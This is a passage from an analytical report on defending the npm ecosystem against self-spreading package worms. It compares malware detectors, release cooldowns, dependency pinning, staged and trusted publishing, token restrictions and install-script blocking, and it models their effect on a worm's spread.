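*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* compared 11 tools on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. It scored them mainly by recall, the share of malicious packages that a tool flags, and precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. IntelGuard, which uses a language model to compare a package's code with descriptions of known malware, had the best balance, with 93.8% recall and 98.2% precision. GuardDog, which uses fixed rules to look for signs such as private data flowing to the network, came second, with 89.9% recall and 97.0% precision.

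Precision depends on how common malware is, and in this test 47% of the packages were malicious. Nearly all releases on a real registry are harmless, so a tool that wrongly flags even 1% of them will produce mostly false alarms. In the table, the shares of harmless packages flagged are calculated from the published results, and the last column assumes, for illustration, that one release in 1,000 is malicious.

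| Detector | Malicious packages flagged | Harmless packages flagged | Correct alerts in the test | Correct alerts if 1 in 1,000 releases is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the code | 98.7% | 85.5% | 50.4% | 0.1% |
| GuardDog | 89.9% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 3.5% |
| IntelGuard | 93.8% | 1.5% | 98.2% | 6% |
| GuardDog and IntelGuard both | 86.3% | 0.4% | 99.5% | 18% |
| GENIE | 46.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 32% |

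Popular packages set off more false alarms than ordinary ones, so the real figures are probably better. But even if IntelGuard's false-alarm rate were a tenth as high, fewer than half of its alerts would be correct. A registry that removed every flagged release automatically would mostly remove harmless ones, so a person usually has to check first. That check may account for much of the hour between the first automated alert about ChainDrop and npm's first removals.

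A scanner's alert is much more likely to be correct when other evidence also suggests an attack. If an account releases forty packages in two minutes and half of all such bursts are malicious, an IntelGuard alert on one of them is about 98% likely to be correct. Package worms often produce such bursts, which makes them easier to confirm than a single malicious release.

Scanning can be quick. GuardDog took 2.55 seconds per package, so one machine could have kept up with ChainDrop's average of ten releases a minute. The slowest tool, a language-model scanner that rechecks its own conclusions over several rounds, took 146 seconds per package and would have needed about 25 copies running at once to keep up.

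Some detectors also get worse with age. A machine-learning tool that caught 87% of malware from 2021 caught only 39% of malware from 2023, because the newer malware was simpler and looked more like ordinary code. IntelGuard stayed above 91% from 2021 onward. But its descriptions come from more than 8,000 published threat reports, some of which may cover malware in the test set, which would make its results better than they would be on a new worm.

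Credential theft was among the behaviours the tools detected least often, because legitimate login libraries use the same functions. Worms depend on it, but they usually do other suspicious things too. The average detection rate was 85% when a package both collected data and sent it out, compared with 40% for collecting alone and 72% for sending alone. The test included many fake packages with misleading names, whereas a worm's releases are new versions of established packages. A scanner could compare each release with the previous version, which should make the malicious addition easier to spot.

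### What removal leaves behind

Taking down malware at its source doesn't always stop its distribution. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) examines a 2025 campaign that targeted users of the programming language Go, though it was not a worm. Go modules, the equivalent of packages, are usually stored in GitHub repositories, but developers normally download them through a proxy run by Google. The proxy keeps a copy of each version so that old projects can still be built after a repository disappears.

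The attackers copied legitimate modules into their own accounts and added code that downloaded malware. Bae and Yagemann found 2,289 malicious versions. By August 2025, the repositories behind 1,586 of them were gone from GitHub. The proxy had supplied at least 1,577 of those versions (99.4%) in July, though some of their repositories may still have existed then. In a smaller test, the copies did outlive their repositories. Of the malicious repositories that had already disappeared in June, 74 had versions in the proxy's index, and the proxy still supplied all 74 in July. After Bae and Yagemann reported their findings, GitHub removed 684 more repositories and the Go team dealt with 1,377 module versions.

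npm both stores and distributes its packages, so a removal there takes effect in one step. But other organizations run mirrors that copy the registry. To build their test set, the researchers who compared the detectors retrieved 4,547 malicious versions from mirrors after npm had removed them. A company that installs through a mirror could keep receiving an infected release until the mirror catches up, which makes D longer for its developers than npm's own timeline suggests.

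### How long infected releases stay available

The best measurements of D come from *A Difference Without a Distinction*, which reconstructed 12 attacks with 41 malicious releases. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A cooldown delays installing a release until it reaches a chosen age, which keeps out any release the registry removes before then. A one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases, and a seven-day cooldown 40.

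The five releases that a one-day cooldown would have let through belonged to two packages, and one of the five has no known removal time. Every other release in the study was removed within 2.5 days, so a three-day cooldown would also have kept out 40 releases. Many of the removal times are uncertain, but this shouldn't make cooldowns look better than they are, because twenty of the times are upper bounds and those releases may have disappeared sooner.

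The choice of incidents matters more, because the study used attacks with detailed public write-ups, mostly on well-known packages that many people and scanners watch. Malware in obscure packages can last far longer. *Pinning Is Futile* cites an average of 209 days from a 2020 collection of attacks, although a few very old cases can raise a mean a lot. By contrast, when pnpm, an alternative to npm's command-line program that uses the same registry, introduced its cooldown, its developers wrote that registries remove most malicious releases within an hour, a third of the median in the reconstructed attacks.

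*A Difference Without a Distinction* also took a census of npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026. It counted a package as attacked only if npm had removed at least one malicious version and the package had at least three clean versions published at least 30 days before its first malicious one. This leaves out packages that attackers created themselves. The census found 1,654 attacked packages with 4,229 malicious versions.

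The study grouped three or more packages into a wave if their first malicious versions followed one another within 72 hours, as they would in a worm outbreak. This gave 17 waves and 16 packages attacked separately, for a total of 33 incidents. The waves included 99% of the attacked packages and averaged 96 packages each.

The census records advisory dates but not removal times. Of the 4,229 malicious versions, 76% had an advisory within a day, 83% within seven days and 90% within 30 days. Advisories often appear after a registry has removed the release, so a one-day cooldown would probably have kept out more than 76%. Still, judging by these figures, the 36 out of 41 in the reconstructed attacks may be somewhat optimistic for less prominent packages.

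### What waiting does to a worm

Suppose that an infected release stays available for D hours and that a publisher waits L hours before installing anything new. The publisher can catch the worm only during the remaining D − L hours, or not at all if L is longer than D. If a share c of publishers' installs wait longer than D, the reproduction number falls to

R(1 − c)

This has the same effect as patching a share of machines in advance, so the worm dies out if c is more than 1 − 1/R. In the earlier invented example of a victim with 10 packages, R equals the number of hours the releases stay up. The median of 3.1 hours gives an R of 3.1, so at least 68% of installs would have to wait. Fewer would be enough if the publishers with the most packages were the ones who waited.

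A cooldown also slows a worm that survives it. If everyone waited a day, each step from one publisher to the next would take at least a day, whereas ChainDrop reached an unrelated publisher in three minutes. Defenders would then have days to respond, even to a worm with a high R.

Few projects chose to wait when it was optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates. In the ten months after GitHub added a cooldown in July 2025, 135 of them (9%) turned it on. If only 9% of publishers' installs waited, an R of 3.1 would fall to about 2.8.

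Most of the projects that kept the cooldown set one general delay, usually seven days, and few used the finer controls. Of the 75 cases where security was the only known motive, 43 followed a warning from an automated checking tool. Many maintainers may therefore be willing to wait but unlikely to look for the setting themselves, which makes the default important.

Dependabot's cooldown also applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes, so a developer who runs an ordinary install can still get a release published a few minutes earlier.

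### Late fixes and missing victims

A cooldown delays security fixes as well as malware. A project that waits seven days stays exposed to a known flaw for up to a week longer. That delay is more dangerous if attackers use AI to exploit newly published flaws, as Guan and colleagues' experimental worm did.

Several tools now let known fixes skip the waiting period. When a developer asks pnpm to repair vulnerable dependencies, it adds the fixed versions to a list of exemptions (Kochan, *pnpm 11.0*). *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that Dependabot, the similar tool Renovate, and Hex, the package manager for Elixir, can lift the wait when someone publishes an advisory about the older version. The npm 12 changelog lists an exemption setting and a warning when the wait blocks a fix. Most of these exceptions depend on an advisory, so a fix that a maintainer releases without announcing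 the flaw has to wait like any other release.

Another objection is that cooldowns work only because other people don't use them. If everyone waits a day, nobody gets infected on the first day, so nobody notices the malware, and it is still there on the second. This would be a serious problem if victims were the ones who usually discovered malware.

A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) replied that people who benefit from a cooldown weren't reviewing updates anyway. The stronger reply is that security scanners and maintainers look for malware without waiting for victims. In *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo*, Gooding (2026) explains that this is why Rust's package manager is adding the setting, since a delay gives both groups time to catch malicious releases.

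No published study appears to have counted who discovered each outbreak. In most of the available accounts, scanners did. For example, StepSecurity's monitoring caught both the April 2026 attack and ChainDrop within minutes. Bae and Yagemann found the Go campaign through a search that began with a public post by a developer who had found a malicious copy of their own project. Like scanning, finding such a copy doesn't require anyone to install it.

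This evidence is limited, partly because much of it comes from companies that sell scanners and have little reason to publicize what they missed. Some discoveries may depend on seeing malware run on real machines, as Unit 42 did with ChainDrop, and those observations would come later if nearly everyone waited. But malware that only victims can recognize would be a problem with or without cooldowns, and many people will keep installing new releases immediately.

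Socket reports a further criticism, that cooldowns are "security theater" because a sophisticated attacker can wait until they end. Malware that lies dormant for a week still has to get past scanners and maintainers during that week, but some of it will succeed. The criticism is weaker for worms, because a worm that waits a week at every step loses the speed that made ChainDrop hard to contain.

### Current defaults

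*Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) described five package managers adding cooldowns in six months. Renovate introduced such a waiting period in 2019, before these worms appeared, because npm lets publishers withdraw a release within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted it.

| Tool | Default cooldown as of late 2026 |
|---|---|
| npm | None. Users can set a number of days. |
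| pnpm, version 11 onward | One day, unless no older release fits |
| Dependabot | Three days, since August 2026 |
| Cargo (Rust) | None. Version 1.100 adds an optional setting. |

npm added its setting in February 2026 but leaves it off unless a user turns it on, according to JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours*. Most JavaScript developers who haven't changed anything therefore have no cooldown.

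pnpm's one-day default is also loose, because pnpm will accept a newer release if nothing older satisfies the project's version range. If a user sets the cooldown explicitly, recent versions of pnpm refuse anything too new and also check releases already recorded in the lockfile. The figures of 36 and 40 releases out of 41 assume this strict behaviour. The loose default would probably have kept out most of the same releases, since an attacked package usually has older versions that fit.

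A cooldown is easy to set incorrectly because npm, pnpm and yarn use different names and units for it (mcollina, *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*). A value of 1 means one day in npm but one minute in pnpm. An outdated program may also ignore the setting, as an old copy of pnpm did in a compromise of the build tool Nx that Nesbitt mentions.

### Checking how a release was published

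A release can also look suspicious because of how it reached the registry. If a project normally publishes from a CI workflow with provenance and a new version arrives without any, someone may have uploaded it with a stolen token. In November 2025, pnpm added an optional rule that blocks any version with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. The rule ranks trusted publishing above provenance, and provenance above no evidence.

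*A Difference Without a Distinction* tested this rule on its 41 malicious releases and flagged 17 of them, in five of the 12 incidents. These were the only five incidents in which the package had published evidence before the attack. Comparing each release only with the previous one would have caught five releases instead of 17, because when an attacker publishes several bad versions in a row, the evidence drops only at the first.

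Together, the rule and a one-day cooldown would have kept out all 41 releases, because the rule flagged all five that the cooldown would have let through. But this is the best case, since for 15 of the 17 flagged releases the attacker had enough access to supply the missing evidence, and more attackers would probably do so if the rule became common.

The larger limitation is that most attacked packages had no earlier evidence to compare with. In the census, only 289 of the 1,654 attacked packages, or 17.5%, had published with provenance or trusted publishing beforehand. Two waves contributed about half of those 289, and without these waves the share would be 9.3%. The study's 95% confidence interval is wide, at 6.5% to 43.9%, because the packages come from only 33 incidents. The rule also can't flag malicious releases that attackers publish through a project's own trusted workflow.

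The rule caused moderate disruption for popular packages. With pnpm 10.29.3, it stopped 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages (1.6%) and 76 of 997 recently updated ones (7.6%) from installing. The blocked release usually belonged to a dependency rather than to the package itself.

One old security fix caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. In 2023, the maintainers of a library for comparing version numbers fixed a vulnerability in version 7 and published the fix with provenance. A month later, one of them released the same fix for version 6 by hand, without provenance. pnpm compares releases in the order they were published, so it treated the version 6 fix as a possible takeover. At least 994 public projects using the rule have had to exempt that release.

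A user suggested comparing releases only within the same major version, which would have allowed the fix. A pnpm maintainer answered that an attacker with a stolen token can publish under any version number. The study's results support the maintainer. Keeping a separate history for each version line would have cleared 14 of the 16 failures in popular packages but missed three of the 17 malicious releases. One of the three was an attacker's release on an old version line of a popular library. It had the same account name as the maintainers' previous release on that line, and neither release had provenance.

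pnpm instead lets users exempt releases older than a chosen age. With this setting, none of the popular packages failed, even when the age was only one day. Recently updated packages still caused problems, and 19 of them failed with an age limit of 30 days. An age limit can't distinguish a new fix published by hand from a new attack, so someone still has to check.

### Refusing updates altogether

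A project can go further than a cooldown by pinning each dependency to an exact version, so that a developer must change the version number to get a new release. This protection is incomplete because a project controls only its direct dependencies. Suppose A needs B and C, and B also needs C. Even if A pins both, a new release of C can still arrive through B if B accepts any recent version of C.

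*Pinning Is Futile* measured the effect of pinning direct dependencies in 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other projects on GitHub. The researchers worked out which dependencies npm would have installed for each project on five dates over a year, first with the project's real version ranges and then with every direct dependency pinned. On average, 432 links in a project's dependency tree accepted new releases without pinning, compared with 428 with it.

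In trees with 498 or more dependencies, which 26% of the GitHub projects had, pinning increased that number. npm normally tries to find one version of each package that suits everything in the tree. Exact pins make this harder, so npm installs several versions of the same package, each with its own dependencies.

The finding that pinning can do harm is less certain for worms. An infected release can enter through a single link, so a second link to a package that the project already accepts updates from may add little risk. The study also counted the updates that actually arrived automatically, and pinning reduced these from 30 to 25 per project on average. This count is probably a better measure of exposure, and it suggests that pinning has a modest benefit.

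Pinning raised the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities from 2.1 to 2.7, assuming that developers didn't update their pins during the year. *Pinning Is Futile* recommends that applications use a lockfile instead, since it sets the version of every dependency in the tree. About 44% of the GitHub projects kept a lockfile with their source code.

### Pinning by a few maintainers

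*Pinning Is Futile* also asked whether a few well-placed maintainers could protect everyone else. It used a network of 1,566,434 npm packages and 7.9 million dependency links from September 2023. To measure an attack's reach, the study gave each package a as its impact

impact(a) = downloads of all packages that the attack reaches / downloads of all npm packages

The attack reaches the attacked package and everything that depends on it through links that accept new releases. Suppose that C has 50 downloads, that A and B depend on C and have 10 and 20 downloads, and that D has 20 downloads and doesn't depend on C. An attack on C then reaches packages with 80 of the 100 downloads, so its impact is 80%. Because impact is weighted by downloads, having many unused dependents adds little to a package's impact.

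The simulated attacker picked a target at random from the 1,000 packages with the greatest impact. Without any defence, the average attack affected 1.93% of npm downloads. The researchers then had up to 100 packages pin their dependencies while the rest accepted all updates. They compared pinning only direct dependencies with pinning the whole dependency tree and passing those pins on to everyone who installs the package. Pinning was most effective when the selection favoured packages that had many downloads and lay on many dependency paths.

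| Packages that pin | Downloads affected, pinning direct dependencies | Downloads affected, pinning the whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| 20 | 1.69% | 0.94% |
| 100 | 1.35% | 0.47% |

Pinning the whole dependency tree in 100 packages reduced the average attack's impact by 76%, while pinning only direct dependencies reduced it by 30%. If other publishers' installs of infected releases also fell by 76%, a worm's R would fall from 3 to about 0.7 and the worm would die out. The study doesn't test this, because its measure counts downloads from a single compromised package and doesn't follow the infection to new publishers.

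*Pinning Is Futile* treats whole-tree pinning as a feature npm would have to add, although npm's publishable lockfile already does something similar. If ordinary libraries used that lockfile, a security fix deep in a library's dependency tree would reach that library's users only after its maintainers updated the lockfile.

The simulation avoids this problem by assuming that the chosen maintainers review every update immediately and recognize all malware. Given how the detectors performed, the second assumption is very optimistic. Immediate review would also require the maintainers of up to 100 packages to be available at all hours, and the study proposes that foundations and companies pay for the work. The pins also give no protection if an attacker takes over one of the chosen packages, which makes their maintainers' accounts even more attractive targets.

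## Limits on who can publish and what runs at install

Cooldowns and scanners are meant to keep infected releases from reaching people who install packages. If an infected release gets through, other controls limit what the worm can do with a stolen credential or when its code can run. In the formula for R, these controls mostly lower q, the chance that an install gives the worm a new credential.

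### Human approval of every release

The most direct way to lower q is to make a stolen credential insufficient for publishing. In September 2025, while the first Shai-Hulud worm was still spreading, Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute told Krebs on Security that npm and all similar registries should immediately require explicit human consent for every release, confirmed with phishing-proof two-factor authentication (2FA). He thought anything less would let such attacks continue and become far more common.

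Ordinary 2FA can be phished. Many people confirm a login with a short code from a phone app, and a fake login page can ask for that code and pass it on. A passkey or hardware security key works only on the site where its owner registered it. Days before the worm appeared, attackers posing as npm asked developers to update their 2FA settings, and malware then turned up in at least two dozen packages.

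Under Weaver's rule, a worm could not publish anything until a person approved it, no matter how many tokens it stole. Attackers could still introduce malware by deceiving a maintainer, but automatic spread from one publisher to the next would stop, or slow to the rate at which people mistakenly approve releases.

The main objection to confirming each release by hand comes from projects that release automatically. The OpenJS Foundation, which looks after many widely used JavaScript projects, ranked publishing by hand with strong 2FA as the most secure option in late 2025 in its guidance *Publishing More Securely on npm*. It recommended this for critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers, but noted that it can slow larger teams. CI gives those teams repeatable releases and a single point of control. Some maintainers also look after hundreds of packages, and confirming every release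 would be a lot of work.

With staged publishing, an automated workflow uploads the finished package to a queue, where nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with 2FA on npm's website or from the command line. The workflow still runs unattended, but its credentials alone can no longer release a package to users. npm made staged publishing generally available in May 2026, and GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining it with trusted publishing and approving releases from a trusted device.

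Staged publishing would have made a large difference to the bursts seen in 2026. In the AntV attack, one account released 639 infected versions in 39 minutes. All of them would have waited in a queue unless the attacker also controlled the maintainer's second factor. Hundreds of unexpected entries in the queue would also have alerted the maintainer to the stolen credential.

Approval confirms that a maintainer wanted a release, but not that the release is clean. The attacker behind ChainDrop put malware into a project's source code, and the project's own workflow built it. A maintainer expecting a release might well have approved that one. Since September 2026, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers have had to wait for npm's malware scan to finish before they can approve a release, which helps only if the scan catches the malware.

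Staged publishing is also optional, and GitHub's announcements don't include the number of packages that use it. pnpm has an optional rule that blocks a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. The rule ranks a staged release above one that a trusted workflow published directly, so once a package has staged a release, users with the rule on can't install later releases that weren't staged. In tests on recently updated packages, *A Difference Without a Distinction* found seven installs that failed under a newer pnpm but not an older one. Five of them failed because a project had staged one release and not a later one.

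### GitHub's plan for npm credentials

A week after Shai-Hulud appeared, GitHub said it would soon allow only three ways to publish on npm: from a maintainer's own machine with 2FA, with a token that expires after seven days, or through trusted publishing. GitHub also planned to replace "classic" tokens, an older long-lived type, with granular tokens, which a maintainer can limit to particular packages and permissions. It planned to replace app-generated codes with phishing-resistant 2FA.

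The rollout has taken more than a year, and the strictest step is still to come.

| Date | Change on npm | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | No new classic tokens | Everyone |
| 9 December 2025 | npm revokes remaining classic tokens and limits login sessions | Everyone |
| February 2026 | Older long-lived write tokens expire; new ones last at most 90 days | Everyone |
| May 2026 | Staged publishing | Maintainers who choose it |
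| June 2026 | 72-hour freeze on publishing after an email change or use of a recovery code | High-impact accounts |
| July 2026 | Tokens that bypass 2FA can no longer change accounts or package settings | Everyone |
| September 2026 | Tokens that can only stage releases | Maintainers who choose them |
| January 2027 (target) | Tokens that bypass 2FA can no longer publish directly | Everyone |

GitHub softened the plan by letting write tokens last 90 days instead of seven and by still allowing maintainers to create tokens that bypass 2FA for automated releases.

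The longer token lifetime probably matters less than it seems. A project that releases regularly always has a valid token on its CI servers, whether it replaces the token every week or every three months, and ChainDrop needed only minutes to use one. The limit mainly affects forgotten tokens, which a thief can now use for up to 90 days instead of seven.

The bypass matters much more. npm cancelled every such token in May 2026, but ChainDrop was searching for tokens of this kind again in August, presumably because maintainers' automated releases still depended on them.

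Logins were another weak point because they never expired on their own, as CERT/CC had warned in 2016. GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) announced sessions that end after two hours. Someone who logs in once a week to publish would have a live session about 1% of the time. After complaints, npm extended sessions to 12 hours, which raises the share to about 7%. Developers who need to log in to install private packages benefit much less, because they may have a live session all day.

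The July 2026 change affects the removal rate. Before it, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), an attacker with a leaked bypass token could create further tokens or add a maintainer to a package. Revoking the stolen token would not have removed an attacker who had done either. Both actions now require a person to pass a 2FA check, so revoking the token is more likely to end the infection.

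The 72-hour freeze is aimed at introductions instead. It gives the real owner time to recover a hijacked account. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) examined the metadata of 1.63 million npm packages and found 2,818 maintainers whose email addresses belonged to expired domains that anyone could buy. A buyer might have been able to take over the accounts without 2FA, and with them 8,494 packages. These packages had only 2.4 dependents on average, so the danger came mainly from the number of packages exposed.

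### What the changes cost maintainers

*npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the end of classic tokens brought broken release pipelines, unclear error messages and documentation that lagged behind the tools. A command-line feature for managing the replacement tokens became available the day npm revoked the old ones.

Adam Jones, a maintainer whom Gooding quotes, argued that neither trusted publishing nor granular tokens worked for people with many packages. They had to set up trusted publishing by hand for each package on npm's website. They also had to replace granular tokens regularly, and because personal GitHub accounts can't share one secret across all their repositories, a maintainer with a hundred repositories might have to update each one.

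GitHub has since dealt with part of this. In February 2026, it added a command that sets up trusted publishing for many packages at once, according to its *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026). But projects that had moved to trusted publishing often kept a token. Until the end of September, they needed one to manage tags, the labels that determine which version people get by default, according to GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026). A worm could steal that token from a project's servers even if the project had followed GitHub's advice.

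The npm tokens introduced in September can stage releases but can't publish them. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes them as an option for projects that can't use trusted publishing yet, but warns that they can still make other changes, such as moving tags. Someone who stole one could change which existing version people receive, but couldn't release new code.

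### PyPI and other registries

PyPI made similar changes earlier. According to Stephane Robert's blog, the registry has required 2FA since January 2024, supports signed attestations like npm's provenance, and freezes each release after fourteen days. Freezing prevents someone with a stolen credential from tampering with an old release that projects have pinned.

The 2FA requirement protects accounts, but a stolen token can still upload a release without anyone confirming it. *A Difference Without a Distinction* reconstructed two PyPI incidents, both after the requirement took effect. In the 2024 incident, a project's own workflow released two malicious versions. An attacker then uploaded two more with a token the project had not revoked, so cleaning up the workflow was not enough.

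Hex, the package registry for Erlang and Elixir, used to advise against publishing from CI. In November 2026 it introduced its own form of trusted publishing and began recommending CI, according to the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *Hex Workload Identity is available!* (2026). RubyGems, Rust's registry and NuGet had added trusted publishing between 2023 and 2025.

### How trusted publishing has held up

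Trusted publishing lowers q because it leaves no stored token for a worm to steal, but adoption is far from complete. *A Difference Without a Distinction* found provenance, which npm attaches automatically to most releases from trusted workflows, on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. The samples include only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, so the share across all of npm is probably lower. The paper also found 188 packages on several registries that had published stable releases with provenance, 19 of which later published a stable release without it.

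In late 2025, the OpenJS Foundation declined to recommend trusted publishing for critical packages. Projects could not require 2FA for releases made this way, attackers could often still publish with tokens, and an attacker who took over an account could change or disable the settings. The foundation thought that trusted publishing, as it worked at the time, would not have prevented Shai-Hulud.

Staged publishing has since resolved the 2FA objection for projects that use it, but attackers can still publish from a compromised maintainer account. In March 2026, an attacker released two malicious versions of a widely used JavaScript library from its lead maintainer's account. The project had already used trusted publishing, and the trusted workflow was sound, but the attacker could publish without it.

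Attackers can also compromise workflows. *A Difference Without a Distinction* counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers, or 2.8% of the malicious versions in its census of npm advisories. Most of them probably came from TanStack, whose workflow released 84 infected versions of 42 packages in May 2026. Such compromises have been rare, but one can infect dozens of packages within minutes.

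The 2.8% doesn't measure how safe trusted publishing is, because most of the attacked packages weren't using it. Only 289 of them had published with provenance or trusted publishing before the attack. If all 46 packages attacked through the trusted workflow were among those 289, attackers used that workflow in about one in six cases. In the rest, they used other ways to publish that had been left open.

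Checking provenance doesn't catch malicious releases published through a trusted workflow, because the record of their origin is accurate. Unit 42 identified the packages from the May wave as the first malicious npm packages with valid provenance. Microsoft found that ChainDrop could also publish through trusted workflows, which would give its packages valid provenance too.

The published guidance therefore focuses on the workflow. CERT/CC advises maintainers to give tokens minimal permissions and to isolate build environments so that untrusted code never has access to publishing credentials. GitHub recommends letting trusted workflows stage releases but not publish them, so that a compromised workflow can't push straight to the registry. Maintainers now have to allow direct publishing for each new configuration. According to npm, configurations created before 20 May 2026 kept it automatically.

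Trusted publishing has also had a security flaw. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that researchers at Bloom Security found it in configurations that maintainers had created but never used. An attacker might have been able to release new versions of the affected packages without stealing credentials. Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and on 2 October GitHub announced that unused configurations would expire after 48 hours. The flaw went unfixed for almost four months while GitHub was urging everyone to adopt trusted publishing.

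### Blocking install scripts

Zahan and colleagues also found install scripts in 33,249 of 1.49 million packages, or 2.2%, after excluding packages such as abandoned ones that nobody used. They followed up on these scripts and found 11 malicious packages.

Even if only a small share of packages have install scripts, they can affect a large share of projects. If dependency trees drew packages at random, a tree of 80 packages would have an 83% chance of containing at least one with an install script. Real trees share many of the same popular packages, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, the potential to affect so many projects helps explain why npm hesitated for ten years to block scripts by default.

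npm 12 blocks dependencies' scripts that the project hasn't approved. It also no longer automatically compiles native code, which is code in languages such as C++ that has to be built for each type of machine. This second change is likely to cause trouble, because a package with native code may install without an error and then fail when a program tries to use it. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) advised developers to run an install with a late version of npm 11, which warns about the scripts that npm 12 would block, then approve the ones they trusted and store the list of approved scripts with the project's source code.

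npm 12 also refuses dependencies that come from Git repositories or other web addresses instead of the registry, unless the user allows them. Git dependencies had been able to run code during an install even when the user had switched scripts off. Projects that rely on unpublished fixes from a repository now have to allow this source explicitly.

npm was late to this. Robert's blog says pnpm began blocking dependencies' scripts in January 2025, eighteen months earlier. Both tools still run the scripts of the project the developer is working on.

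ChainDrop struck four weeks after npm 12 came out but still relied on a script that ran during installation. Enough developers and servers must have been using older versions, or allowing scripts, for the worm to reach 14 namespaces. Microsoft's first recommendation after the attack was to update to npm 12.

Even if everyone updates, blocking scripts will only partly reduce q, because malicious code can still run when a program first uses the package. A CI server that installs a project's dependencies and then runs its tests may run that code within a minute or two. Blocking scripts helps most when a machine installs a package but never runs it, or when a program includes a dependency but never loads it. It does not prevent infections that start without an install, as ChainDrop's could.

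Nicholas Zakas, who created the code-checking tool ESLint, proposed a different rule, according to Gooding: npm would let a package add install scripts only in a new major version. Dependents that use caret ranges would then not receive a new script automatically. ChainDrop's copies added their script in what looked like ordinary bug-fix releases, which npm could have refused under this rule. Attackers could respond by putting the code in the body of the package. But the rule would be a small burden, since few packages have scripts, and it would protect people who had never updated npm.

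More broadly, Zakas argued that GitHub had concentrated too much on credentials. Some will always get stolen, so a registry should look for unusual releases, much as card companies look for unusual purchases, and ask for extra verification when it finds one.

### Comparing the controls

A control that the registry imposes lowers R for every worm that depends on the route it closes, but an optional one does so only to the extent that the publishers a worm reaches have adopted it.

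| Control | What it changes | Who it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of direct publishing with bypass tokens (January 2027) | q, for stolen tokens | All npm publishers | Workflows that may publish directly |
| Staged publishing | q, and D for releases that nobody approves | Projects that choose it | Approval of a release that contains malware |
| Trusted publishing | q, by removing stored tokens | Projects that choose it | Compromised workflows, leftover tokens, hijacked accounts |
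| Account freezes | Introductions | High-impact accounts; since September 2026, everyone who uses a recovery code | Stolen tokens |
| Blocking install scripts | q, and the time between infections | People using npm 12 or pnpm | Code that runs when a program uses the package |

Optional controls on publishing also have an incentive problem. A maintainer who adopts staged publishing takes on extra work, and most of the benefit goes to the people who install the package. Blocking install scripts mainly protects the person who blocks them, though it also protects everyone who uses their packages. Install controls may therefore spread more easily than publishing controls when both are optional.

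The combined effect of two partly adopted controls depends on whether the same people adopt both. Suppose R is 3.1, as in the earlier example, and that half of publishers wait long enough before installing to avoid the worm, while half require approval for every release. If publishers adopt the two controls independently, R falls to 3.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.8, and the worm dies out. If the same half adopts both, the worm still spreads among the other half, and R is about 1.6. Requiring approval then adds nothing, because the publishers who require it already avoid the worm by waiting. Careful maintainers probably tend to adopt several controls at once, so the second case is likely closer to reality.

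The change planned for January 2027 avoids this problem because it applies to every publisher, so it could do more than any of npm's optional features. A stolen token would then no longer be enough to release an infected version. A worm could still spread without human approval, mainly through workflows with permission to publish directly, including every configuration from before 20 May 2026 that its maintainers have not tightened. GitHub could close that route by making all workflows stage their releases, which would amount to Weaver's proposal and end fully automatic publishing on npm. Neither step would cover tokens for other registries, and the May 2026 outbreak spread from npm to PyPI.
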